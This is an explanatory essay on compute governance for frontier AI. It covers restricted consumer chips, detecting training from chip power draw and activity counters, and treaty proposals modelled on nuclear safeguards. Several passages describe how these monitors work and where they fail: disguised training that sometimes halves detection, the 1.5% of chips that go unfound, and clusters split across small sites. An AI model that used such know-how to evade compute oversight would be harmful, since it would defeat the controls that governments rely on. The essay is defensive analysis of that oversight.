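The proposals above mostly concern data centres. Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published as *AI 2040*, also has a fallback in case consumer hardware becomes powerful enough to train a frontier model. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments could combine the fallback's two measures by requiring tradable permits only for ordinary consumer chips and letting manufacturers make unlimited numbers of redesigned ones.

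A gaming chip that cannot train AI would be hard to design. Games already use AI models to sharpen pictures, so the chip needs fast matrix multiplication. It also needs 32-bit arithmetic to work out where objects are, and training software uses that too. A designer could reduce the memory or the speed of the links between chips, but the owner could probably still train small models. "Cannot train AI" would then have to mean that even a very large number of the chips would be little use for training a frontier model.

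Inspectors could test samples at the factories and compare the number of unmodified chips made with the number of permits, without visiting anyone's home. But some people would lose legitimate uses of their own devices. QVAC, a software project, has released tools for fine-tuning language models on phones' graphics processors, which lets people adapt a model without sending their data to a company. Students also use gaming cards to learn how to train models. A rule could allow small training jobs, but the chip would then need some way to measure their size.

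### Who controls the machine

Many people object to a chip that won't do what its owner wants. One Astral Codex Ten reader, who runs a powerful home computer built from old server parts, was "especially scared" of redesigned consumer chips and compared them to DRM, the technology that restricts what people can do with films or software they have bought. The objection applies even if the owner doesn't want to train a dangerous model, because an owner who can't inspect or change part of a machine has to trust whoever controls that part not to add other restrictions later.

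Governments could answer most of this objection by restricting only data-centre chips. Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals for AI rules generally leave out consumer hardware, and Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about Plan A's main rules. Few people have an H100 at home, and companies that rent chips from a cloud provider already accept limits on their use.

This answer has two weaknesses. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* warns that some gaming cards could substitute for data-centre chips, so leaving them out creates a gap. The gap is probably tolerable while gaming cards remain poor at frontier training, but Plan A's backup measure would close it by restricting the chips people have at home. Data-centre chips also become cheap as they age, and people like the worried reader buy them second-hand. A permanent restriction would still bind the new owner,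 even though the chip might by then be too slow to matter.

### Restricted chips and denatured plutonium

Restricted chips, like the denatured plutonium proposed in 1946, are an attempt to keep a technology useful while removing its danger. The HC1 is the closest match to denatured plutonium because its restriction is part of its physical structure. The owner would need a factory to make a new chip to change the model's fixed weights, just as a thief with denatured plutonium would have needed an isotope separation plant.

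Most of the other restrictions depend at least partly on software, secret keys or small control circuits. A software flaw or a stolen key could remove the restriction from a great many chips at once, whereas someone undoing denaturing would have to process the plutonium kilogram by kilogram.

An inspector can check for denaturing by measuring gamma rays, without relying on the owner. A chip emits nothing comparable to show whether its restriction is present and working, so someone has to verify the design, the factory that made the chip and any software changes since. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that inspectors should aim for chips that show when someone has tampered with them, much as the IAEA relies on seals, rather than expect protection that nobody can break.

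Even perfect seals would protect only the chips that had them. An inspector who finds only restricted chips at one site still needs to know whether the owner has unrestricted chips somewhere else, just as an inspector who found denatured fuel would have had to ask about separation plants.

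## Telling what a chip computes from its power draw and activity counters

Inspectors could also leave chips unrestricted and measure what they do. A working chip draws power, heats up and moves data in amounts that depend on the program. In 2026 several research teams tested whether they could recognise training from these effects without looking at the program, data or model.

### Why training leaves a pattern

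A chip uses energy when its transistors switch and when it moves data. Multiplying large matrices draws a lot of power because it keeps most of the chip's circuits busy. The power draw falls when the multipliers wait for memory or for another chip. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded the power draw of Nvidia chips ten times a second during 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which trains a finished language model further, and 405 runs of inference. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) sampled the current flowing into a single chip about ten million times a second. The two sets of recordings show how the stages of training and inference differ.

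| Stage | What mainly limits the chip | Power draw |
|---|---|---|
| Training: running examples forward through the model | arithmetic | high, for a short time |
| Training: working backwards to find how to change each weight | arithmetic | more variable, for longer |
| Training: updating the weights | memory | a brief dip |
| Training: saving a copy of the weights | storage | close to that of a waiting chip |
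| Inference: reading a question | arithmetic | high, for a short time |
| Inference: writing an answer | memory | lower, for longer |

Training repeats the first three stages many thousands of times. In a typical model layer, the forward stage takes one matrix multiplication and the backward stage takes two. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect training on a piece of text to use about three times as much energy as running the forward stage alone.

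The weight update is the easiest stage of training to recognise. The chip fetches every weight and its stored adjustments, does a few calculations and writes the results back. It spends most of this time moving data, so its power draw drops. Inference has no such stage, and a developer cannot train a model without updating its weights.

The pattern is stronger when many chips train one model together, because they all have to exchange adjustments before any of them can start the next step. Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) describes how power alternates regularly between high during calculation and low during synchronisation. According to *EasyRider* (2026), the power draw of large clusters may fall by 80 to 95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. The drop is smaller if the chips can calculate and communicate at the same time.

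The power that inference draws depends more on what users are doing. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that it closely follows the number of requests in progress and whether the chip is reading new ones. But when Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests running at once, many of them began and ended together, so the power rose and fell at regular intervals. An inspector who looked only for a regular rhythm would mistake some inference for training.

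### Identifying what one chip is doing

Rahman and Tajdari used nine counters that Nvidia chips already have, which measure such things as power draw, temperature, how busy the chip is and how much data goes in and out. They read the counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of graphics processor, from a laptop card to the B200. The runs covered 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 others, such as simulations, rendering and cryptocurrency mining (a table in the paper counts only 16 others). They used a random forest to classify each 30-second stretch as training or not. A random forest runs the readings through hundreds of decision trees, each a series of tests, and combines the results by vote.

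The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of training workloads and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other workloads as training. In a separate test on ordinary workloads it had not seen, it averaged 97.6%. It also worked on a chip model missing from its examples when those examples came from the eight other models, but when they came from a single consumer card, it was often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips.

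These tests used machines with at most eight chips, so they do not show how well the method would work on a training run spread over thousands. The method also relies on activity readings from the chip itself, so inspectors would need the protections against false readings that Rahman and Tajdari specify.

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 to pick up the magnetic field, which changes with the current, so they did not have to rely on the chip's own reports. Of their 930 five-second recordings, 510 were of training and 170 of inference, using 17 language models, and 250 were of 25 workloads unrelated to AI. Their software sorted the recordings into these three classes with 97% accuracy, whereas always answering "training" would have scored 55%. They tested it only on language models absent from the data used to develop it, so it could not have succeeded by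 memorising each model's trace. A much slower instrument might be enough, since accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 samples a second.

The 97% is the share of all recordings that the software classified correctly, not the share of training it detected. The task was simpler than it would be in a working data centre. During "inference", the chip only read prompts and never generated text, although a chatbot spends much of its time doing that. Every recording of training contained at least one complete weight update. The models had between 4 billion and 21 billion weights, far fewer than frontier models. Most of the non-AI workloads were short routines, such as sorting numbers, rather than whole programs, such as a climate model. A second chip might behave differently from the one tested.

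When the operator disguised training, the detection rate stayed high in most of the 2026 tests but fell below half in the worst cases. The disguise often slowed training or reduced how much the model learned somewhat.

### Comparing a chip with its owner's declaration

Inspectors could instead ask the owner to declare what a chip does and then check for anything else. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this with 23.4 hours of current recordings from one H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. The software learned what the current looked like during this work, so it needed no examples of forbidden work. It then checked the recordings in five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar.

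The detector caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training that Kimpson scored, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is a very good result for detection, but it is much weaker evidence about false alarms, because the chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours. The chip generated text for less than half an hour. That caused no false alarms, but such a short test cannot rule out a rate of about six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would give the inspectors of a 10,000-chip hall more than 1,100 an hour.

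A company that serves many models would also have a lot to declare, and inspectors would have to record each kind of work under supervision. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the examples, the software flagged all of it, although it was part of the declared work.

An alarm from this system means only that the chip is doing something undeclared. When the chip ran ordinary non-AI programs that were not on the list, the alarm was on 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to investigate but may have an innocent explanation.

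Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tried to avoid relying on trusted counters or a probe. In their method, the inspector sends the chip puzzles and times the answers, which take longer if the chip is busy with another program. They tested several kinds of puzzle on two Nvidia chips, the T4 and the H100, while language models ran on the same chip. Larger language models generally caused longer delays.

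They also filled 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, gave the chip a puzzle that required reading the data. If the data had been moved to the host computer's slower memory, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer. The delay would reveal that an owner had cleared the chip's memory to make room for a large model.

These delays show that something is using the chip or its memory, but not whether it is training a model. The competing programs in the experiments all ran inference, and Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss something or give a false alarm. The tests also take resources from permitted work. Sixty gigabytes is three quarters of a typical H100's memory, and the puzzles that run continuously use extra power and slow the chip's other programs.

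### Measuring from further away

A large training run can use tens of thousands of chips, so putting a probe on each one would mean installing and protecting a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on the supply to a whole data centre. Their software looks for the regular rise and fall in power draw that training causes, which repeats about once a second in the simulation. The timing drifts because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so the software tracks it with a method borrowed from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. If the operator does not try to hide the training, five minutes of readings are enough to detect at least 96% of runs, with false alarms for 1% of sites running inference instead.

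The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. If the power rises and falls exactly once a second, a meter that averages over a full second includes one high phase and one low phase in every reading, so all its readings are the same. In the simulation, averaging over a second reduced detection to about a third.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw rather than measuring it in a real data centre. They based the simulated training on published measurements, but had to build their own model of inference and choose how much its power varied. Measuring a single chip would not have been enough either, because the training rhythm changed the power draw by only about 0.4% on one A100, which has no other chips to wait for.

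Chaudhary, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry*, moved the measurement further away, to the substations that supply data centres. They wanted to warn grid operators about sudden swings in demand, but their method could also help to find a training run that spans several sites, because the power at those sites should rise and fall together. They calculate how much of the variation the sites share. If N sites vary equally and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the result is:

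synchronisation index = (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) ÷ N

For three unrelated sites, the correlation ρ is 0 and the index is 1/3. If ρ is 0.8, the index is about 0.87. In a simulated grid with three data centres, the index separated synchronised periods from normal ones much better than chance.

This method works without access to a data centre, but someone has to know in advance which substations supply it. It compares sites, so it would not identify a training run confined to a single building. Chaudhary and colleagues also assume one reading a second and synchronised episodes lasting 10 to 30 seconds, far slower than the rhythm Kimpson and colleagues simulated. If real training follows the faster rhythm, a substation's ordinary readings may not show it.

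### False alarms when forbidden training is rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if hardly anyone is breaking the rules. Suppose inspectors take one reading from each of 10,000 chips, 1% of which are doing forbidden training. The detector catches 97% of the forbidden training and gives a false alarm for 3% of the other chips.

| | Chips | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden training | 100 | 97 |
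| Everything else | 9,900 | 297 |
| Total | 10,000 | 394 |

Only 97 of the 394 alarms are true, or about 25%. The reading is still useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 32, and it gives inspectors a much shorter list of chips to examine. But they would be wrong three times out of four if they accused every owner on the list.

Rahman and Tajdari report that when their classifier flagged training, it was correct about 97% of the time. But more than 60% of their runs were training. If only 1% of readings came from training, the error rates they measured would mean that about 25% of its training alerts would be correct.

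A second reading can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the example, about 94 of the 97 true alarms would recur, but only about 9 of the 297 false ones, so 91% of the chips that set off both alarms would be doing forbidden training. If the false alarms all have a lasting cause, all 297 recur and the second reading adds nothing. If two thirds of them do, about 201 false alarms recur along with the 94 true ones, and only 32% of the alarms that recur are true.

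Kimpson found errors that repeating the measurement would not correct. One version of the software that Gargiulo and Kulp published classified every window of prompt reading by the 168-million-weight model as training, although the software had learned from examples of prompt reading by larger models. Another published version flagged only 2.4% of the prompt reading but missed some of the undeclared training entirely.

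A chip's normal behaviour also changes from day to day. Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of one recording of text generation. That reference wrongly flagged 11% of the rest of the recording and 29% of the same work on other days. An inspector would therefore learn less from ten readings on one unusual day than from ten spread over several days.

Kimpson and colleagues had to limit false alarms when they extended their detector from five minutes to a whole day. A day contains 288 five-minute readings. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a site with no large training run would have about a 94% chance of at least one that day. They therefore combine the evidence from successive readings and raise an alarm only when the total is strong enough. Only 3 of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run caused an alarm.

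This method's calculation assumes independent errors, but Kimpson and colleagues warn that this may not hold at a real site. Some background activity might continue for weeks, for example. They also found that an A100's power-management system produces a slow rhythm of its own whenever the load varies. They suggest keeping a list of harmless rhythms for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments.

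Inspectors could also combine different kinds of measurement, since two power meters on the same cable would mostly make the same errors. The data that chips exchange during training has its own pattern, which an unusual power supply would not normally disturb, so a power meter and a network monitor would be less likely to give false alarms at the same time.

### What the measurements leave open

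Most of these methods try to identify a kind of computation. Whether that computation is permitted depends on the rules and on facts a power trace does not contain, such as the model's purpose, the size of the whole run and whether the developer has a licence. If half of the innocent chips in the example were doing permitted training, even a perfect training detector would flag them too, and only 2% of the chips it flagged would be breaking the rules.

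Knowing the size of a training run would help, but each chip's readings may look much the same whether it belongs to a group of eight or of many thousands. Inspectors would have to work out which chips were training the same model and for how long. Power draw is less useful for estimating a run's size than for identifying the kind of work, because the energy per operation varies with the number format and the data. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that power draw puts only a weak limit on how much computation could be hidden.

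A detector might also miss some forbidden work because that work is inference. It would probably put chips generating text for reinforcement learning in the same class as chips generating answers for customers.

Because temperature and power readings contain no code, weights or customer messages, companies and governments may accept them more readily than an inspector who reads their files. But inspectors would eventually have to examine more sensitive evidence to decide whether a flagged training run was legal, for example by checking the developer's records or rerunning part of the declared work. They could limit these checks to flagged runs.

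Inspectors would also have to know where the chips were, because someone has to protect the counters, clamp the probe around the right cable or install the meter at the right building. None of these methods would find chips in a warehouse the inspectors didn't know about.

The signal also ends when the computation does. A chip that finished training yesterday and answers customers today draws power like any other chip answering customers, so an inspector who arrived the day after a training run ended would have no signal from it left to measure. A particle of plutonium, by contrast, would still be radioactive years after the plant had closed.

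Continuous recording would partly solve this problem. Nine counters read once a second produce 777,600 numbers a day, or about 3 megabytes at four bytes each. That is just over a gigabyte per chip per year, so inspectors could keep the records and recheck them when they had new suspicions. The records would not cover anything the chip did before recording began.

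## Treaty proposals that treat AI chips like nuclear material

Inspectors can measure a chip's power draw only if they know where the chip is and are allowed near it. Several groups have drafted international agreements that would give inspectors that information and access, borrowing registers, declared sites, export bans and inspectors from nuclear treaties. The weak points in the nuclear comparison are easier to find once it is written as rules.

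### Training as enrichment

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) offers the most careful version of the comparison. It likens training an AI model to enriching uranium, rather than a chip to plutonium, and describes the limits of the analogy. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. If training is like enrichment, a chip is like a centrifuge, and the trained model is the product to worry about, like highly enriched uranium.

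Centrifuges are as ambiguous as chips. A large power reactor needs about 20 tonnes of fuel a year at 4.5% uranium-235, which takes about 125,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment effort) if the waste still contains 0.3%. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, and producing that much at 90% enrichment takes about 5,400 units. A plant that fuels a single reactor could therefore make about 23 significant quantities a year instead. An inspector can count the centrifuges to work out how much enrichment the plant could do, but not whether it is making reactor fuel or highly enriched uranium.

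Enriching uranium to 4.5% takes about three quarters of the work needed to reach 90%. Similarly, AI developers who start from a finished model can add abilities with far less computation than the original training took.

The comparison does not extend to what the two technologies produce. Enriched uranium leaves particles from which inspectors can tell how far it has been enriched, a method called environmental sampling. In January 2023 inspectors found particles of 83.7% uranium-235 at Iran's Fordow plant, where Iran had declared enrichment up to 60%. Iran said the level had fluctuated by accident. The particles showed what the centrifuges had produced, though not what Iran had intended. Baker, who argued in 2023 that verifying AI agreements could become manageable, notes in an appendix that AI has no equivalent of environmental sampling. A trained model is also easy to copy, whereas a second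 kilogram of enriched uranium takes as much work as the first.

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments might want to control AI through its chips. Large-scale AI needs so many chips and so much power that outsiders can detect it. An owner can keep people away from a chip more easily than from data or algorithms. Computing power is easy to measure, and only a few companies can make the chips. All four concern how easily a government could control chips, and none depends on chips being dangerous in themselves.

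They recommend leaving small-scale computing and non-AI computing out of the controls. They also warn that some narrow models that need little computation could still be dangerous, and a government that watched only large collections of chips would miss them.

### Which chips the proposals cover

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like today's methods. They suggest that international monitoring might apply to any collection of more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the book's website, would allow only member states to own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

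Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, published a fuller draft in November 2025, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit unmonitored clusters to the equivalent of 16 H100s.

Plan A followed on 9 July 2026. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, and Axios' *First look* (2026) says it aims to slow the development of superintelligence so that the world is ready when it arrives. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, explains its main steps in *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would find the existing chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones, and put all of them in data centres that each country could audit.

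| | The 2025 draft agreement | Plan A, by Alexander's account |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | any chips that could train or run AI, if enough of them are together | high-end AI chips |
| Who must register | owners of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | chip factories, buyers and data centres |
| Gaming hardware | free below the limit | free unless production grows a great deal |
| Scientific computing | allowed, but every supercomputer is monitored | registered if the machine uses AI chips |
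| Running finished models | allowed in monitored facilities | allowed in audited data centres |
| Training new models | needs approval above 10²² operations, banned above 10²⁴ | allowed up to a ceiling that rises over time |
| Checks on use | inspectors on site, cameras, power and network measurements, reruns of declared work | audits, proof of which code ran, and eventually a switch that lets either country stop the chips |

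The draft agreement's limit of 16 follows from its limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit speed would need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴. With the book's limit of eight, both would take twice as long. Someone with an unmonitored cluster could therefore train small models freely but would need years to break the ban.

The ban on training is strict enough that nobody could train a model like DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, from scratch. Existing models have a separate limit of 10²³ operations for further training, because people have already downloaded many of them and the drafters see no way to stop their use. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 probably took roughly that much. The draft counts reinforcement learning as training, but its definition does not specify whether to include the computation that generates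 the model's attempts. That computation could be a large part of the total, as systems that generate text on H20s show.

The drafters concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They avoid drawing one by adding up the total processing performance and memory of all the chips in a cluster, whatever their makers sold them for. In processing performance, 16 H100s equal about 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards or 38 RTX 5090s.

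The drafters say that few individuals own 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, and that nobody would cross the line by owning a few old games consoles. They are right about consoles, since even the Air Force's Condor Cluster, built largely from PlayStation 3s, would count as only about one H100 if its rated speed was for 32-bit numbers. But 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards would reach the threshold, and they would have cost about $77,000 at the launch price. The definition also treats chips in the same place as a cluster even if nobody has connected them, so read literally, it could cover a gaming café with 48 computers that each have one of these cards.

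The draft would certainly cover many universities, because its example of a cluster above the limit is three servers in one building with eight H100s each. Scientists could keep working in monitored facilities, and the draft would encourage AI research on specific applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling. It would also allow exceptions to the training limits for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

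Under the draft, states should avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers so that checks are easier. This rule is modelled on the 1991 START treaty, which banned long-range missiles at space-launch sites. Separation would be difficult at the JUPITER supercomputer, where every superchip contains both an AI chip and an ordinary processor. According to the draft, the burden of separation might outweigh the benefit. Inspectors could instead restrict the precision of the chips' arithmetic. An H100 limited to 64-bit numbers would be about 15 times slower at its peak than one using 16-bit numbers, so it would be poor for training AI but still useful for simulation.

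### How a register turns chips into evidence

Under the draft agreement, states would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, move it to a declared site and register its chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. If an inspector then found an unregistered cluster of 1,000 H100s, it would be a violation whatever the chips were computing.

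The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed a ban on national plutonium reactors that would have worked in the same way. Such a rule is even more necessary for chips than it was for reactors, because far more people have innocent reasons to own chips. Under the draft agreement, the parties must also assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits without permission is aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors therefore don't have to argue about motives, much as under the IAEA's rules on missing plutonium.

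An unregistered cluster would still be only weak evidence that its owner was training a forbidden model. Honest owners sometimes forget to declare hardware or misread the rules, as the OPCW's many requests for fuller declarations from chemical plants suggest. A laboratory that failed to declare a third server would have broken the chip agreement, but inspectors would need to check what the server had been running before concluding that the laboratory had trained a forbidden model.

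Inspectors can count chips for a register without the measurement errors of plutonium accounting, because chips are separate objects and many have serial numbers. The draft treats broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, which would stop an owner from writing off good chips as scrap.

Factories are also a good place to start counting chips. The drafters say that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that inspectors could tell current AI chips from phone chips by their large stacks of fast memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. Inspectors at the factory can't tell what a buyer will run on a chip, however, so the draft also requires continuous monitoring at every declared site. If the available methods don't give inspectors enough assurance, the owner has to switch the chips off, and inspectors have to keep checking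 that they stay off.

### The chips that nobody finds

A register's usefulness depends on how many chips governments can find. In *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide and the rest appear in sales records. Summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare.

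If the world has the equivalent of 15 million H100s, the missing 1.5% is equivalent to 225,000 of them. Running together at 30% of their peak speed, these could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 17 days. In practice they would belong to different owners in different countries, but even a tenth of them could complete the run in less than six months. *An International Agreement* makes a related point against plans to monitor only new chips, since the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

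The AI Futures Project answers that a hidden project would need to do much more than finish one training run. It calculates that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and gain a decisive advantage. That is one reason the plan tries to achieve its aims within a decade or two. The calculation is much less certain than a count of chips. In *additional research for plan a*, the team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects while writing and are still substantially uncertain.

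Monitoring looks cheap compared with the chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and that monitoring might add 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. For a $20 billion data centre, that is $20 million to $200 million. Some of the equipment does not exist yet. Alexander says it would take one to two years to get ready, but he is not a neutral judge, because he has recommended grants to organisations working on it.

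### Whether chip controls reach everyone

Critics of the nuclear model object that AI is a general-purpose technology (for example, Klyman and Piliero in 2024 and a June 2025 essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers). Nuclear technology has a few uses, mostly in specialised plants, while people use AI in offices, hospitals, schools and armies. Rules designed for nuclear technology may therefore be far too broad for AI.

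Supporters of chip controls reply that their rules would apply to a small part of the world's computing hardware. Sastry and colleagues use the term "AI chips" only for high-end chips made for data centres. These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and need special cooling and a lot of power. Most are in a limited number of very large buildings, which a government could inspect without checking anyone's laptop.

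This is a good answer to the fear that there would be too many places to inspect, but it does less to protect secrets, because a single large data centre may work for a hospital, a bank and an arms manufacturer at the same time. Having fewer buildings could even worsen the problem that Vaynman and Volpe call integration, by putting more secrets in each one. The draft agreement tries to address this by allowing more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Military and intelligence data centres would still need some form of check, and a rival government might suspect those sites most.

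A post on the forum LessWrong similarly objects that chips are general-purpose, so controls on them reach every user. Controls on uranium affect mines, fuel plants and reactors, because hardly anyone buys it.

Alexander answers such objections in his essay for Astral Codex Ten by comparing chips to prescription drugs such as Xanax, an anxiety medicine that some people become addicted to. American factories that make Xanax and pharmacies that sell it have to register and accept inspections. The rules annoy doctors and patients and sometimes contribute to shortages, but a month's supply still costs about $14, and most people never notice the rules. He thinks Plan A would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries, ranked by regulatory burden, to about the 95th percentile. He bases this guess on his own estimate, a chip expert's and an AI model's, which differed a good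 deal.

The comparison with Xanax works better for people who own computers than for people who use AI, because a rule can affect AI users without touching anything in their homes. After 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander considers this a real loss of freedom, although he doubts that companies would still be giving away such expensive models by then. Developers would have to publish their research instead, so that other companies with enough chips could build comparable models, but this would be of little use to someone who wanted to run a new model on a gaming card.

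The LessWrong objection is therefore partly right. Controls on large clusters would indirectly affect almost every user of AI, through the services and models available to them. But the controls would not have to cover every chip owner, and a government could enforce them without searching homes. Controls on uranium also affect people who never see any, since they pay for guards and inspections through their electricity bills, but the effect is much smaller.

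### The quarrel between Amodei and Huang

In January 2026, the US government was opening the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that month that selling such chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, called the comparison "stupid".

Amodei's and Huang's positions are compatible. Amodei thinks powerful AI will matter enormously for military strength, so a country that sells a rival the means to build it is giving away a decisive advantage. Huang was objecting to the idea that chips are like nuclear weapons, which are made to destroy, when people use Nvidia's chips for games, medicine and thousands of other things. A product doesn't have to be a weapon for its sale to strengthen a rival's military. In 1941 the United States cut off oil exports to Japan, whose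 navy depended on them.

Amodei's argument depends on how many chips China gets, who buys them and what alternatives those buyers have. Ten H200s would not affect the balance of power. The roughly 879,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved by May 2026 could change it greatly if they all arrived, but they had not all arrived by November. Even if they did, comparing the sale to selling a nuclear weapon exaggerates how directly it leads to harm, because a company that buys H200s still has to build a data centre and train a model, and may want the model only for a harmless purpose such as recommending clothes.

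Huang's objection is correct about a single chip, but it does not show that a large sale is safe. One centrifuge is also nearly useless to a bomb maker, but governments restrict centrifuge exports because a few thousand together can enrich enough uranium for a bomb. Both men have money at stake, since Nvidia earns billions of dollars from selling chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese companies that want to buy them.

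### What the size of a cluster shows

Many researchers take the middle position that single chips are harmless and the risk lies in large clusters. The draft agreement is based on this idea. It also gives rough estimates of how hard clusters of different sizes would be to find, so readers can compare what a cluster could do with the chance that anyone would notice it. The times below use the agreement's assumption that the chips run at half their 8-bit speed.

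| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations | How hard the drafters expect it to be to find |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | challenging |
| 100 | 117 days | may start to be quite difficult below this size |
| 1,000 | 12 days | unclear |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | less than 3 hours | easy |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the strict limit in under two weeks, and the drafters are not sure that anyone would find it. They would rely on sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. They set the limit below the level at which they expect a model built with 2025 methods to be dangerous, so one run slightly above it would probably not be a disaster.

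The table also shows how quickly an owner could misuse a registered cluster. Inspectors can use the IAEA's conversion time for plutonium metal, 7 to 10 days, to estimate roughly how often they need to visit. A registered hall of 100,000 H100s could pass the training limit within a few hours, so the draft provides for continuous monitoring because occasional visits would be of little use.

The number of chips at a site is better evidence that a forbidden training run is not happening there than that one is. Suppose every forbidden run needs at least 1,000 chips in one place. An inspector who finds only 100 chips at a site can then be confident that no such run is happening there, since the likelihood ratio is close to zero. Finding 10,000 chips shows only that the owner could be carrying out a forbidden run.

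A small site is less reassuring if its owner has many of them, since 63 sites with 16 H100s each would have more than 1,000 chips in total. The draft agreement therefore also counts chips as one cluster if they work together on the same task or if their servers are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than most homes can get. Memory also limits what small sites can do. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to train a model with about 80 billion weights by the common method that needs 16 bytes for each. A model with a trillion weights would have to be split among at least 13 such sites, and the slow links between them would make training very inefficient. But an inspector who visited one site would see only 16 chips and would need the network records to discover the other 12 sites.

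Cluster size is a much worse guide to inference. The same 1,280 gigabytes can hold a trillion weights at one byte each, with some room for users' requests, so someone with a stolen copy of a very capable model could run it on a cluster that the draft agreement leaves unmonitored. The drafters recognise this and argue that governments have to stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because controls on inference would be more invasive. In August 2025, they did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for ordinary use to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Governments now have more reason to worry about existing models. Alexander's essay for Astral Codex Ten reports that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism.

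Any fixed limit on cluster size also becomes less effective over time. The draft agreement cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same level of ability out of reach, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two years and 0.6 after three. After four years it would be 0.2, less than one RTX 4090, so the rule would apply to ordinary gamers who own that card.

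*Introducing Plan A* says that a deal between governments that do not trust each other becomes impossible once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous model, because anyone could hide a few of them. Plan A's main answer is to finish before then. The draft agreement would instead restrict research into better training methods. Its drafters admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the necessary skills. Governments would check on those people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence, and most of that evidence would not come from chips.
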